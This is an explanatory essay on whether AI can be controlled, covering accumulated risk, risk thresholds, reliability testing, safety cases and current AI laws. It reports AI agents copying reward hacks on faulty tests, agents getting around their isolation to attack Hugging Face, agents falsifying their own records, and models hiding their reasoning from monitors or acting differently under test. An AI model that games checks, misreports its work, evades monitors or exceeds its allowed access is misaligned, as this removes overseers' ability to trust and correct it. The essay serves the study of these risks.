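After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested, only the increase of 0.18 was statistically significant. The fall of 0.42, the only sign of distraction, narrowly missed significance, and the larger third study did not replicate it. In every group of that study, participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

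The experiments are good evidence that people can worry about both at once. But they measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, not how ministers spend their time or how foundations spend their money. A foundation cannot spend the same million dollars on both preventing extinction and checking hiring software for racial bias. Any two causes compete for money, though, so that competition does not show which of them deserves it.

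The critics also treat control as a problem for the future. By late 2026, AI agents had broken into real computer systems. These break-ins were both a present harm and a failure of control, so someone who cares only about present harms now has a reason to work on control.

### Yampolskiy's warning against giving up

Yampolskiy thinks that no superintelligence can be controlled, but he tells researchers not to abandon safety work because of his result. He points out that mathematicians kept working after Gödel's incompleteness theorems, and argues that partial safety is better than none. He also quotes Yudkowsky's objection that anyone who calls safe AI impossible is making a claim about every approach people will ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute it.

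Yampolskiy's own paper gives some support to people who want to give up on controlling advanced AI. He writes that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they invest resources in it. But they often keep working on a problem after proving that it is hard. No known method quickly finds the shortest route through every large set of cities, yet delivery companies plan good routes every day.

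The comparison with mathematics is partly helpful. After Gödel, mathematicians kept proving what they could, and developers could similarly build only the systems they can check. But the comparison is weakest for uncontrolled superintelligence, the case that worries Yampolskiy most, because such a system might kill everyone, while an unprovable statement is harmless.

He also seems to contradict himself. The same paper says that safer AI is the best anyone can hope for, and that this is "not a sufficient level of safety" when humanity's existence is at stake. He has even written that partial safety does not exist for such risks. If that were literally true, partial safety could not be better than none.

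He can keep most of both claims by recognizing that a safety measure can be too weak to justify building a superintelligence but still worth having if somebody builds one anyway. Suppose a measure reduces the chance of extinction from 50% to 10%. A 10% chance of killing everyone is far too high to justify going ahead, but if a reckless company went ahead regardless, the measure would be among the most valuable inventions in history.

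This holds even if every safeguard eventually fails, as Yampolskiy believes. A safeguard with a 10% chance of failing each year lasts ten years on average, and reducing that chance to 1% extends the average to a hundred years.

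## Whether imperfect control is enough

Most of the theorems rule out only perfect control, and people don't have perfect control over cars, medicines or each other. Anyone who accepts the theorems still has to decide what failure rate is acceptable. That depends on how many times control could fail and whether people can recover when it does.

### How small risks add up

Suppose a system has a chance p of failing each time someone uses it. It gets through one use safely with probability 1 − p, and through N independent uses with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

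1 − (1 − p)^N.

The formula works for years as well as for uses.

| Risk of failure each year | Chance of at least one failure in a century |
|---|---|
| 1% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% |

To keep the risk over a century below 1%, people would have to keep the annual risk at about 0.01%. Constant use makes small risks add up in the same way, as Großmann warns.

If p never changes, failure becomes certain in the long run, which fits Yampolskiy's thesis that every security system eventually fails. But if the risk keeps falling, failure can remain unlikely for a very long time. Suppose the risk is 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third, and so on. Failure is still certain eventually, but its chance is only about 5% after a century and 13% after a million years.

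Some of the risk may also come only once. If the first superintelligence turned out well and then kept later systems safe, a 5% risk would still be 5% after a century instead of growing each year, though few people would call that safe.

### Failures people can recover from

When failures are recoverable, the chance that at least one will happen is not very informative. In a large country someone dies on the roads almost every day, so the chance of at least one fatal crash this year is practically 100%, whether the roads are getting safer or more dangerous. The useful measure is the total harm, which people can weigh against the benefits of driving. A 0.1% annual chance of a billion-dollar accident costs a million dollars a year on average, and an insurer could cover that risk.

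Nobody can insure against extinction, and it would leave no later years in which the benefits could make up for the loss. What matters is therefore the chance that it ever happens, which is why supporters of a ban emphasize accumulated risk. Counting expected deaths can hide the difference between extinction and other risks. With about eight billion people alive, a 0.01% annual risk of extinction means 800,000 expected deaths a year, fewer than the roughly 1.2 million people who die on the world's roads each year. Most people would still consider the extinction risk much worse, because extinction would also end everything that might have followed.

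Many failures lie between these extremes. Uuk and colleagues describe a scheme by Stix and colleagues that sorts losses of control by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" is mild and brief, a "bounded" loss of control is severe but people can end it, and a "strict" one is severe and lasting. A bounded loss of control could be a national disaster, but investigators would still be able to study it afterward.

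AI companies also treat irreversible harm as special, although not always consistently. *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, gives potentially irreversible harm as one reason certain risks need unusual precautions. A developer's policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) covers catastrophes that are "instantaneous or irremediable", so it would also cover a sudden catastrophe that people could repair.

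### When one failure leads to another

The formula assumes that failures are independent. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether AI agents copy one another's cheating. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions told agents not to bypass the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if its code passed the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

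Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. Vaid then let agents read a record of their teammates' code that showed whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model's weights did not change, so testing a single agent would have missed most of the problem.

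Agents needed little encouragement to start cheating. In teams whose record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions explaining that the system labels code as accepted if it passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone who read that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record who did not read it.

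Catching a cheat did not stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated too. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each network, and let each agent see the code of six neighbors. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds when the planted honest agents stayed silent, but ended at 12% when they posted warnings. Only 2% of agents cheated when none of their neighbors did, compared with 44% when at least one neighbor did.

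This matters most where people rely on several agents to check each other. If three agents each cheat 7% of the time independently, all three cheat about once in 3,000 cases. But if the first agent's cheat is accepted and each of the other two then copies it 94% of the time, all three cheat in about 6% of cases, which is about 180 times as often.

Dependence between agents' failures can make a first failure less likely. Suppose that 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of failing. If they fail independently, about ten will probably fail, and at least one almost certainly will. If they all fail together or not at all, there is a 99% chance that none fail and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. A company can probably recover from ten failures, but it may not recover from a thousand at once. A calculation that ignores dependence will therefore miss the risk of an irreversible failure.

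The experiments cover only programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. The habit of cheating did not always last. Among agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who had not. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

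### What is known about loss of control

The formula is only as good as the value of p, and nobody has measured p for loss of control. Uuk and colleagues, who reviewed 19 studies, chose to judge the quality of the evidence instead. They looked at eight properties that theorists associate with loss of control:

- acting autonomously in pursuit of goals
- copying itself without help
- learning the wrong goal in training
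- persuading people
- exploiting flaws in its reward
- resisting shutdown
- knowing its own situation, such as whether it is being tested
- deceiving people strategically

Three authors independently rated whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. They settled disagreements by majority vote. A property counted as "highly plausible" only if at least one study with mostly reasonable ratings supported it and none contradicted it.

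No property reached that level. Six were rated "weakly plausible", with the broadest evidence for strategic deception. Self-copying was rated "speculative" because the only two studies had conflicting results. A model's awareness of its own situation was rated "weakly implausible", but that rating depended heavily on how strict the scoring was, and newer evidence counts against it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is newer than the models in the review, could often tell when it was being tested.

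None of the studies scored well on whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. Uuk and colleagues think this may be unavoidable for the most dangerous properties, because responsible researchers cannot create the conditions needed to find out. A regulator who waits for strong evidence that an AI can escape permanently might not get it until an AI has done so.

They conclude that governments should neither dismiss the risk of losing control of AI nor divert resources from better-documented risks, and should keep funding better evaluations. They want regulators to accept weaker evidence for loss of control than for risks with simpler causes, and to prefer tests of what a model does over its statements about itself. They also recommend incident reporting, but warn that people might not detect the worst incidents or recover from them.

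The best-documented incident so far happened after the period they reviewed. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep apart. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Like the agents in Vaid's experiments, many had impossible tasks, which they had been given unintentionally. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended.

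OpenAI had relied on isolation to keep the agents' failures independent. Once isolation failed, the agents shared methods for cheating and divided up the work, and most of the agents using the message board at the height of the attack took part in it. This was a serious failure of control, but people recovered from it. METR's account is limited because its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable, and because some of the agents under investigation had falsified small parts of their own records.

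The evidence is weaker still for models that outsiders cannot examine. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who say the two companies' strongest internal models have been difficult, if not impossible, to control in tests. The sources report that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for monitors. Some insiders think the problems can be fixed, while others want to stop training new models.

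The anonymous employees may be mistaken, and the article gives no failure rates. But they have seen models that outsiders cannot test, and neither company disputed the account in its reply to Axios. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face attack supports Anthropic's point, since one of the models involved was unreleased.

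### How much risk is acceptable, and who decides

Engineers in other industries often work to numerical limits on risk, and *Upper bounds on tolerable risk* collects many of them. American bridge designers aim for a chance of failure of about 1 in 4,300 over a bridge's life, or 1 in 320,000 a year if the bridge lasts 75 years. American guidance for airliners calls for catastrophic failures to be rarer than one per billion flight hours.

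Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025) that if one nuclear meltdown in ten million years is acceptable, the acceptable chance of extinction from AI must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He says today's AI is 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. He seems to reach this figure by spreading a 10% chance of catastrophe, the estimate of Google's chief executive, over about a century, which gives roughly 0.1% a year.

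The physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate the chance that a superintelligence escapes human control. His precedent, according to *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, is the first atomic test, which Arthur Compton approved after putting the odds of a runaway fusion reaction at slightly less than one in three million. Compton could use the physics of nuclear reactions, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Yampolskiy puts them at 99% or more, while Belrose and Pope put the chance of extinction at 1%.

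A fixed limit also ignores the risks that AI might reduce. Suppose other dangers pose a 0.1% annual risk of extinction, and a superintelligence would halve that risk but add a 0.01% annual risk of its own. Building it would lower the total annual risk to 0.06%, even though the risk it added would be many times Russell's limit. *Upper bounds on tolerable risk* rejects this kind of argument on the grounds that people face no looming threat that only superintelligence could avert. If that is right, people can wait to build it until the risk from AI is much lower.

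AI companies mostly use another kind of threshold. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), 16 developers committed at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to define the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they adequately reduced it. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compared what the leading companies then wrote about cyberattacks. Anthropic's February 2026 policy had no threshold for cyberattacks. The table compares the other two companies' thresholds with limits from elsewhere.

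| Who set or proposed it | Threshold | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Extinction risk between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion | Probability |
| OpenAI, "critical" level | For example, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help | Ability |
| Google DeepMind | A model helps enough with major cyberattacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Added harm |
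| California and New York law | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Severity |

Of these, only Russell's proposal limits the probability of an irreversible failure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that tests of ability measure what a model can do, not how much risk it poses. Two models equally skilled at hacking could pose very different risks if one reliably refused to attack anyone.

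Anterola and colleagues propose expressing misuse thresholds as expected harm, which is the number of attacks times the chance that each succeeds times the damage it does, minus the harm that would occur without AI. This method suits cybercrime, which mostly does recoverable damage and costs about $500 billion a year, though that estimate could be off by a factor of two or more. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to recommend a number. For AI that automates AI research, they would base the threshold on an unusual jump in the pace of progress.

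It also matters who applies the threshold. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" level for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI still planned a broad release, with the most powerful hacking abilities initially limited to trusted testers. Limiting access may have been a reasonable precaution, but OpenAI wrote the threshold, tested its own model against it and chose the response.

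In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 specialists from government, business, universities and civil society about 98 statements. The specialists generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that outsiders should be able to check them. They worried that companies might underestimate risks to stay below a threshold, and that nobody has reliable methods for estimating those risks. They did not agree on how to justify any particular threshold.

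### Evidence that control is catching up

An imperfect safeguard is easier to accept if it is improving faster than the danger grows. If the number of tasks agents do grows tenfold in a year while the failure rate per task halves, the number of failures still grows fivefold. The annual number of failures falls only if the failure rate falls faster than use grows. If failures also become more damaging, the rate has to fall faster still to reduce the total harm.

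Researchers would therefore need to track failure rates and abilities together over several generations of models. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) does part of this by reporting the length of tasks that agents can complete and rating incidents by how far the agents knowingly overstepped their instructions and how much they tried to hide it.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions during cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Judging which model was safer would also require knowing how many attempts each made and under what conditions. Investigators could calculate incident rates if they had the access that METR asks for in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, including complete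 records, permission to rerun the models, and a way to search training data for similar incidents.

A falling rate could also mean that models have become better at hiding their failures. Testers can check for this by planting known violations. If monitors catch 90 of 100 planted violations and find 45 real ones, there were probably about 50 real ones in total, provided they were no harder to spot than the planted ones. A deceptive model might make its violations much harder to spot, so testers would need to plant violations that other models have tried hard to conceal.

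The most convincing evidence would be a series of successful predictions. Before training each new model, a developer would publish the failure rate it expected. Outsiders would then measure the rate with tests the developer had not used in training, including tests in which agents see each other's accepted work, as Vaid recommends. If the rate kept falling as predicted through several large jumps in ability, people would have good reason to think that control was catching up with capability. Current signs suggest the opposite. Mills's sources say that the gap between capability and control is widening, and Uuk and colleagues expect safeguards to fall behind without a deliberate effort, because far more money goes into making AI capable than into safeguards.

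The risk of irreversible failure is even harder to measure, because nobody can observe how often such failures happen, and no feasible number of failure-free tests could establish a risk as low as Russell's limit. Researchers have to rely on near misses. Nuclear engineers can do this because they understand how a failed pump might lead to a meltdown. A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* doubts that we would learn as much from such modeling about loss of control, where the result depends mostly on experts' guesses. Fewer near misses would suggest that control was improving, but until someone understands how near misses turn into catastrophes, researchers can't use them to determine whether the remaining risk is 1% or one in a million.

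## What regulators can require when safety cannot be proved

Regulators usually have to decide whether a company may build or release an AI system before anyone can measure how dangerous it is. One simple rule would be to refuse permission until the company proves the system is safe. If no such proof can exist, this rule amounts to a permanent ban, even if the legislators who passed it expected a proof within a few years.

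The effect of a law requiring proof that AI is safe depends on what the law accepts as proof. Courts convict people on proof beyond reasonable doubt, a much lower standard than mathematical proof, and judges might well interpret an AI law the same way. The law would also have to name the property that companies must prove. Companies can prove some precise properties, such as that a particular program always halts, but nobody has defined "safe" precisely enough to prove it. A law that demands mathematical proof is therefore likely to be either too easy or impossible to satisfy.

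### Two kinds of mistake

A regulator who licenses AI systems can err by approving an unsafe system (a failure of soundness) or refusing a safe one (a failure of completeness). Agarwal's trilemma implies that no fast procedure can avoid both mistakes for every system. A regulator who must decide in a reasonable time and never approve an unsafe system will therefore refuse some safe ones.

Suppose 100 companies apply for licenses, 90 with safe systems and 10 with unsafe ones, and each safe system would bring $1 billion in benefits. Of these, 85 of the safe systems and one of the unsafe ones would pass the tests. The table shows the total of the benefits lost by refusing safe systems and the damage done by unsafe ones.

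| Policy | Safe systems refused | Unsafe systems passed | Cost if each unsafe system does $10 billion of damage | Cost if each does $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require proof, which 20 safe systems have | 70 | 0 | $70 billion | $70 billion |
| Require proof, which no system has | 90 | 0 | $90 billion | $90 billion |
| Rely on tests | 5 | 1 | $15 billion | $1,005 billion |
| License everyone | 0 | 10 | $100 billion | $10,000 billion |

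If an unsafe system does $10 billion of damage, about as much as the NotPetya malware did, relying on tests is by far the cheapest policy. But if the damage exceeds $85 billion, even a rule that nobody can satisfy costs less than relying on tests. A rule that amounts to a ban may therefore be the right one, though legislators should compare the costs before passing it.

For a single application, the regulator should grant the license if

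p × L < (1 − p) × B,

where p is the probability that the system is unsafe, L is the loss if it is, and B is the benefit if it is safe. With a benefit of $1 billion and a loss of $1 trillion, p has to be below about 0.1%. If the loss is human extinction, p would have to be so small that nobody could measure it.

Who has to provide the evidence also matters. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, declined to approve the sedative thalidomide. She could not show that it was dangerous, but American law required the company to show that it was safe, and she found its evidence inadequate. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, mostly in countries that had allowed its sale. No drug company could have supplied a mathematical proof of safety, and Kelsey did not ask for one. If she had been wrong, the company could have returned with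 better data.

Refusing to approve a safe system can also lead to deaths, for instance if it would have found a cure for a disease. People who die waiting for a cure seldom know that a regulator delayed it, but the public hears about a disaster that a regulator allowed. Regulators therefore have a personal reason to be more cautious than the balance of harms justifies.

### Consensus instead of proof

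The best-known call for a ban, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, calls on governments to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". Neither condition requires proof of safety. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the statement's publication on October 22, 2025, and named the political strategist Steve Bannon as another signatory. More than 71,000 people have signed it.

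Scientists often reach a consensus without proof. They agree that smoking causes lung cancer because many kinds of evidence support that conclusion. They can also agree that a new machine is safe before anyone turns it on. Before the Large Hadron Collider started in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth and other bodies at higher energies for billions of years without creating such a black hole.

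Superintelligence has no natural precedent that scientists could study, so they would have to rely on theory, tests of weaker systems, and whatever guarantees the designers had built in. They might still agree that a system was safe, for example if theory had correctly predicted how several generations of weaker systems behaved. Scientific agreement is therefore a demanding condition, but it can be met without proof.

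Requiring scientists to agree that superintelligence *will* be built safely is more demanding than requiring them to agree that it *can* be, because a reckless company could ignore a safe design.

The statement does not specify which scientists count or how many have to agree. Yampolskiy thinks catastrophe is almost certain, while Belrose and Pope think extinction very unlikely, so a panel that included all three would probably not agree. A broad consensus does not have to be unanimous, but a government would still need a procedure for establishing one, and whoever chose the panel could largely determine the result. Many of the people who know most about these systems also work for companies that want to build them.

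A scientific consensus can be wrong. If Yampolskiy is right that no superintelligence is controllable, scientists could reach the required consensus only by mistake. Requiring a mathematical proof would guard against that mistake, but it could also make the ban permanent.

Requiring public buy-in makes sense because the public would bear the risk, but a popular system can still be dangerous. According to thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the organizers' polling found that 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo.

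### What testing can establish

Aircraft and nuclear engineers faced a similar problem when computers began to control machines that could kill hundreds of people. They wanted software that almost never failed, and they needed a way to know they had it.

If a system fails with probability p in each trial, its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is roughly e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n trials without a failure, testers can therefore be 95% confident that

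p < 3/n.

Showing that a system fails less than once in a billion trials takes about three billion trials without a failure. If each trial is an hour of flight, a single aircraft would have to fly for more than 340,000 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993), who worked at NASA, considered a flight computer that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers with one such computer would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 computers running at the same time, they would still wait 114 years.

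Butler and Finelli also showed that two obvious remedies don't solve the problem. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, the chance that a program would fail on a given input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and it would take about 340,000 years to find the last one.

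The other remedy is to have three teams write the program separately, then use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Although the programmers had worked separately, their mistakes tended to cause failures on the same inputs.

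Testing cannot show whether very reliable versions of a program fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that fail together once in ten million hours, about a thousand times as often as they would if they failed independently. Testers could run them for a century and would probably see no joint failure, so they might wrongly conclude that the versions fail independently.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in another paper in 1993. If testers know nothing about a program beforehand and it runs for a thousand hours without failing, they should give it only about an even chance of running another thousand without failing. Other evidence, such as a good record with similar programs, can improve those odds, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that it could justify a claim of only one failure in a billion hours.

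Developers can often test AI much faster than people will use it, which is an advantage over flight computers. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could expect to reach their standard in about 16 months. An AI that makes one critical decision a day might be testable this quickly, though someone would also have to check that each of its answers was right.

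A chatbot that answers a billion prompts a day and fails once in a billion prompts would fail about once a day. To show that it would fail less than once a century on average, its developer would need more than 100 trillion trials without a failure, which would cost over a trillion dollars at one cent each.

All these figures are reliable only if a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. Navaie (2026) points out in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that an advanced model may hide unsafe behavior during an evaluation.

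### From failure rates to safety cases

Butler and Finelli concluded that people could either accept a failure rate high enough to measure or give up measuring it, and that "neither option is very appealing". Aviation regulators largely gave up measuring the failure rate of software. Nuclear engineers have often designed systems so that the software doesn't need a failure rate too low to measure.

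Aviation authorities want catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be rarer than one per billion flight hours. But DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, gives no guidance on predicting software reliability from statistics about its development. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's statement that the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". DO-178C instead sets goals for how engineers write and check the code, with stricter goals where failure would have worse consequences. For the most critical software, engineers have to trace every requirement to the code and show, among other things, that their tests exercise each condition in every decision.

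These rules don't prove that the software is safe, or even that it meets the numerical target. They have worked well on the whole, but they can fail if the engineers' assumptions are wrong. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down. The software did what its designers had specified, but they had let it rely on a single sensor and had assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and correct the problem.

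Nuclear engineers put safeguards in layers, so that no single part has to be nearly perfect. At Sizewell B, a British reactor that opened in 1995, a computer system can shut the reactor down in an emergency, and so can a separate hard-wired system. The operator can therefore claim a lower level of reliability for the software, which takes less testing to show. For example, testers need only about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 emergencies.

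An AI regulator could similarly insist that preventing a catastrophe never depend on one model's good behavior. If an AI helps to run a power grid, hard-wired limits could prevent it from overloading a line, whatever commands it sends. This approach suits AI with a narrow job much better than superintelligence, which, unlike a reactor, could look for ways around its safeguards.

Somebody has to explain why a system's tests, procedures and backups together make it safe enough. Engineers do this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain began to require safety cases from offshore oil and gas operators after 167 people died on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988. The operator writes the case, and the regulator checks it for flaws.

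For an AI company that wants to test how well its agents can hack, the main claim might be that the test will not harm anyone else's computers. Its supporting claims might be the following:

- The agents cannot reach the internet, because a specialist team tried to get out of the test environment and failed.
- The agents cannot coordinate, because they have no way to exchange messages.
- If an agent does get out, staff can stop it within a minute, as they have done in drills.

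In a safety case for the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI would have had to state, with evidence, that its agents could not communicate. A good reviewer might then have found the weak point before the agents did. The main advantage of a safety case over a test score is that reviewers can challenge each assumption separately.

The main danger is that people write safety cases to justify decisions they have already made. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case, which Charles Haddon-Cave later called "a lamentable job from start to finish" in his official review. The people who prepared it had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had been flying for decades.

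Navaie wants reviewers to treat every claim that an AI system is safe as false until it survives serious attempts to refute it. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that nine discussed their limitations but none cited an independent check of its main claim. Ten papers are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest that independent checks are uncommon. If so, companies that write safety cases will have to rely on research that nobody has independently verified.

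Companies can write a persuasive safety case without a proof, so a law that requires a safety case is not automatically a ban. But Navaie also argues that the evidence should be stronger when a failure would be more severe and harder to reverse. Engineers could probably meet that standard for a power-grid controller. A regulator who applied it to superintelligence would need extremely strong evidence and might never get it. The requirement would then act as a ban unless better evidence appeared.

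### What current laws demand

No major AI law requires companies to prove their systems are safe. According to the law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), AI laws in California and New York, along with parts of the European Union's AI Act, generally require developers to assess risks and disclose how they manage them.

| Law | Where it mentions loss of control | Main duties | Proof of safety required? |
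|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The code, as a risk that signatories must assess | Human oversight of high-risk systems; risk assessment for the most powerful general models | No |
| California, SB 53 | The findings and the definition of an incident | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | The definition of an incident | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | No |
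| Illinois, SB 315 | The definition of an incident | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | No |

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate, they must be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar, which is a modest form of control. But the article covers AI for listed purposes such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in certain regulated products, so it does not apply to a general-purpose model on its own.

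Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. The code lists loss of control among four risks that signatories must always assess, and defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Signatories may proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They must also give the AI Office a detailed justification, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This comes close to requiring a safety case, but each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

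The three American state laws share a template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of their duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Governor Gavin Newsom approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* in September 2025. New York delayed enforcement of its law until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and the Illinois law takes effect the same month.

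All three laws define a catastrophic risk by both the casualties or damage a single incident would cause and what the model does. One listed act is "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The texts, including the copy of the Californian law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), do not define control. A jailbroken model has evaded its developer's control but not its user's, so a court would have to decide whose control matters.

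Developers have to report loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, so that rule would not have required a report. Another clause might have, because it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Many of the near misses that researchers need for studying irreversible failures would therefore go unreported.

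A proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, would lower this bar by counting loss of control as an incident even if it caused no harm, according to the analysis *Congress moves at tech pace*. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the bill in July 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). However, as of mid-September, none of the AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

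The state laws require large developers to publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow it. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which matters because the strongest models are often unreleased. Companies may not make misleading statements about these risks, but a statement made reasonably and in good faith is exempt even if it turns out to be wrong. The laws don't set a maximum level of risk, so a company could comply by publishing a framework with weak thresholds and following it.

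Until Illinois acted, the states had no systematic way to check whether companies followed their own frameworks. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois became the first state to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin in 2028, and fines under the law can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

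The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to unredacted documents and forbids developers from making payment depend on the result. The auditors report whether the company has substantially complied with the law, but they don't have to decide whether its models are safe. The text also bars large developers from operating a frontier model in Illinois unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a fee. This requirement resembles licensing, except that a company has to provide information rather than show that its model is safe.

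Legislators have considered stronger rules. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that, according to the law firm Willkie (2025), would have prohibited companies from deploying a model if doing so created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", but the amended law replaced that version. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which had a similar standard, but Newsom vetoed it. A California Legislature analysis describes SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch".

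A ban on unreasonable risk would require companies to do more than disclose risks, but it would not require them to prove their systems safe. Courts already judge whether drivers, doctors and manufacturers have taken reasonable care, usually by comparing them with others in the same field. That is harder with frontier AI, where a handful of companies set the usual practice and all may be taking too much risk. Companies also could not be sure beforehand what a judge would consider unreasonable. Regulators could reduce this uncertainty by specifying what a safety case must contain and treating companies with a good one as having taken reasonable care.

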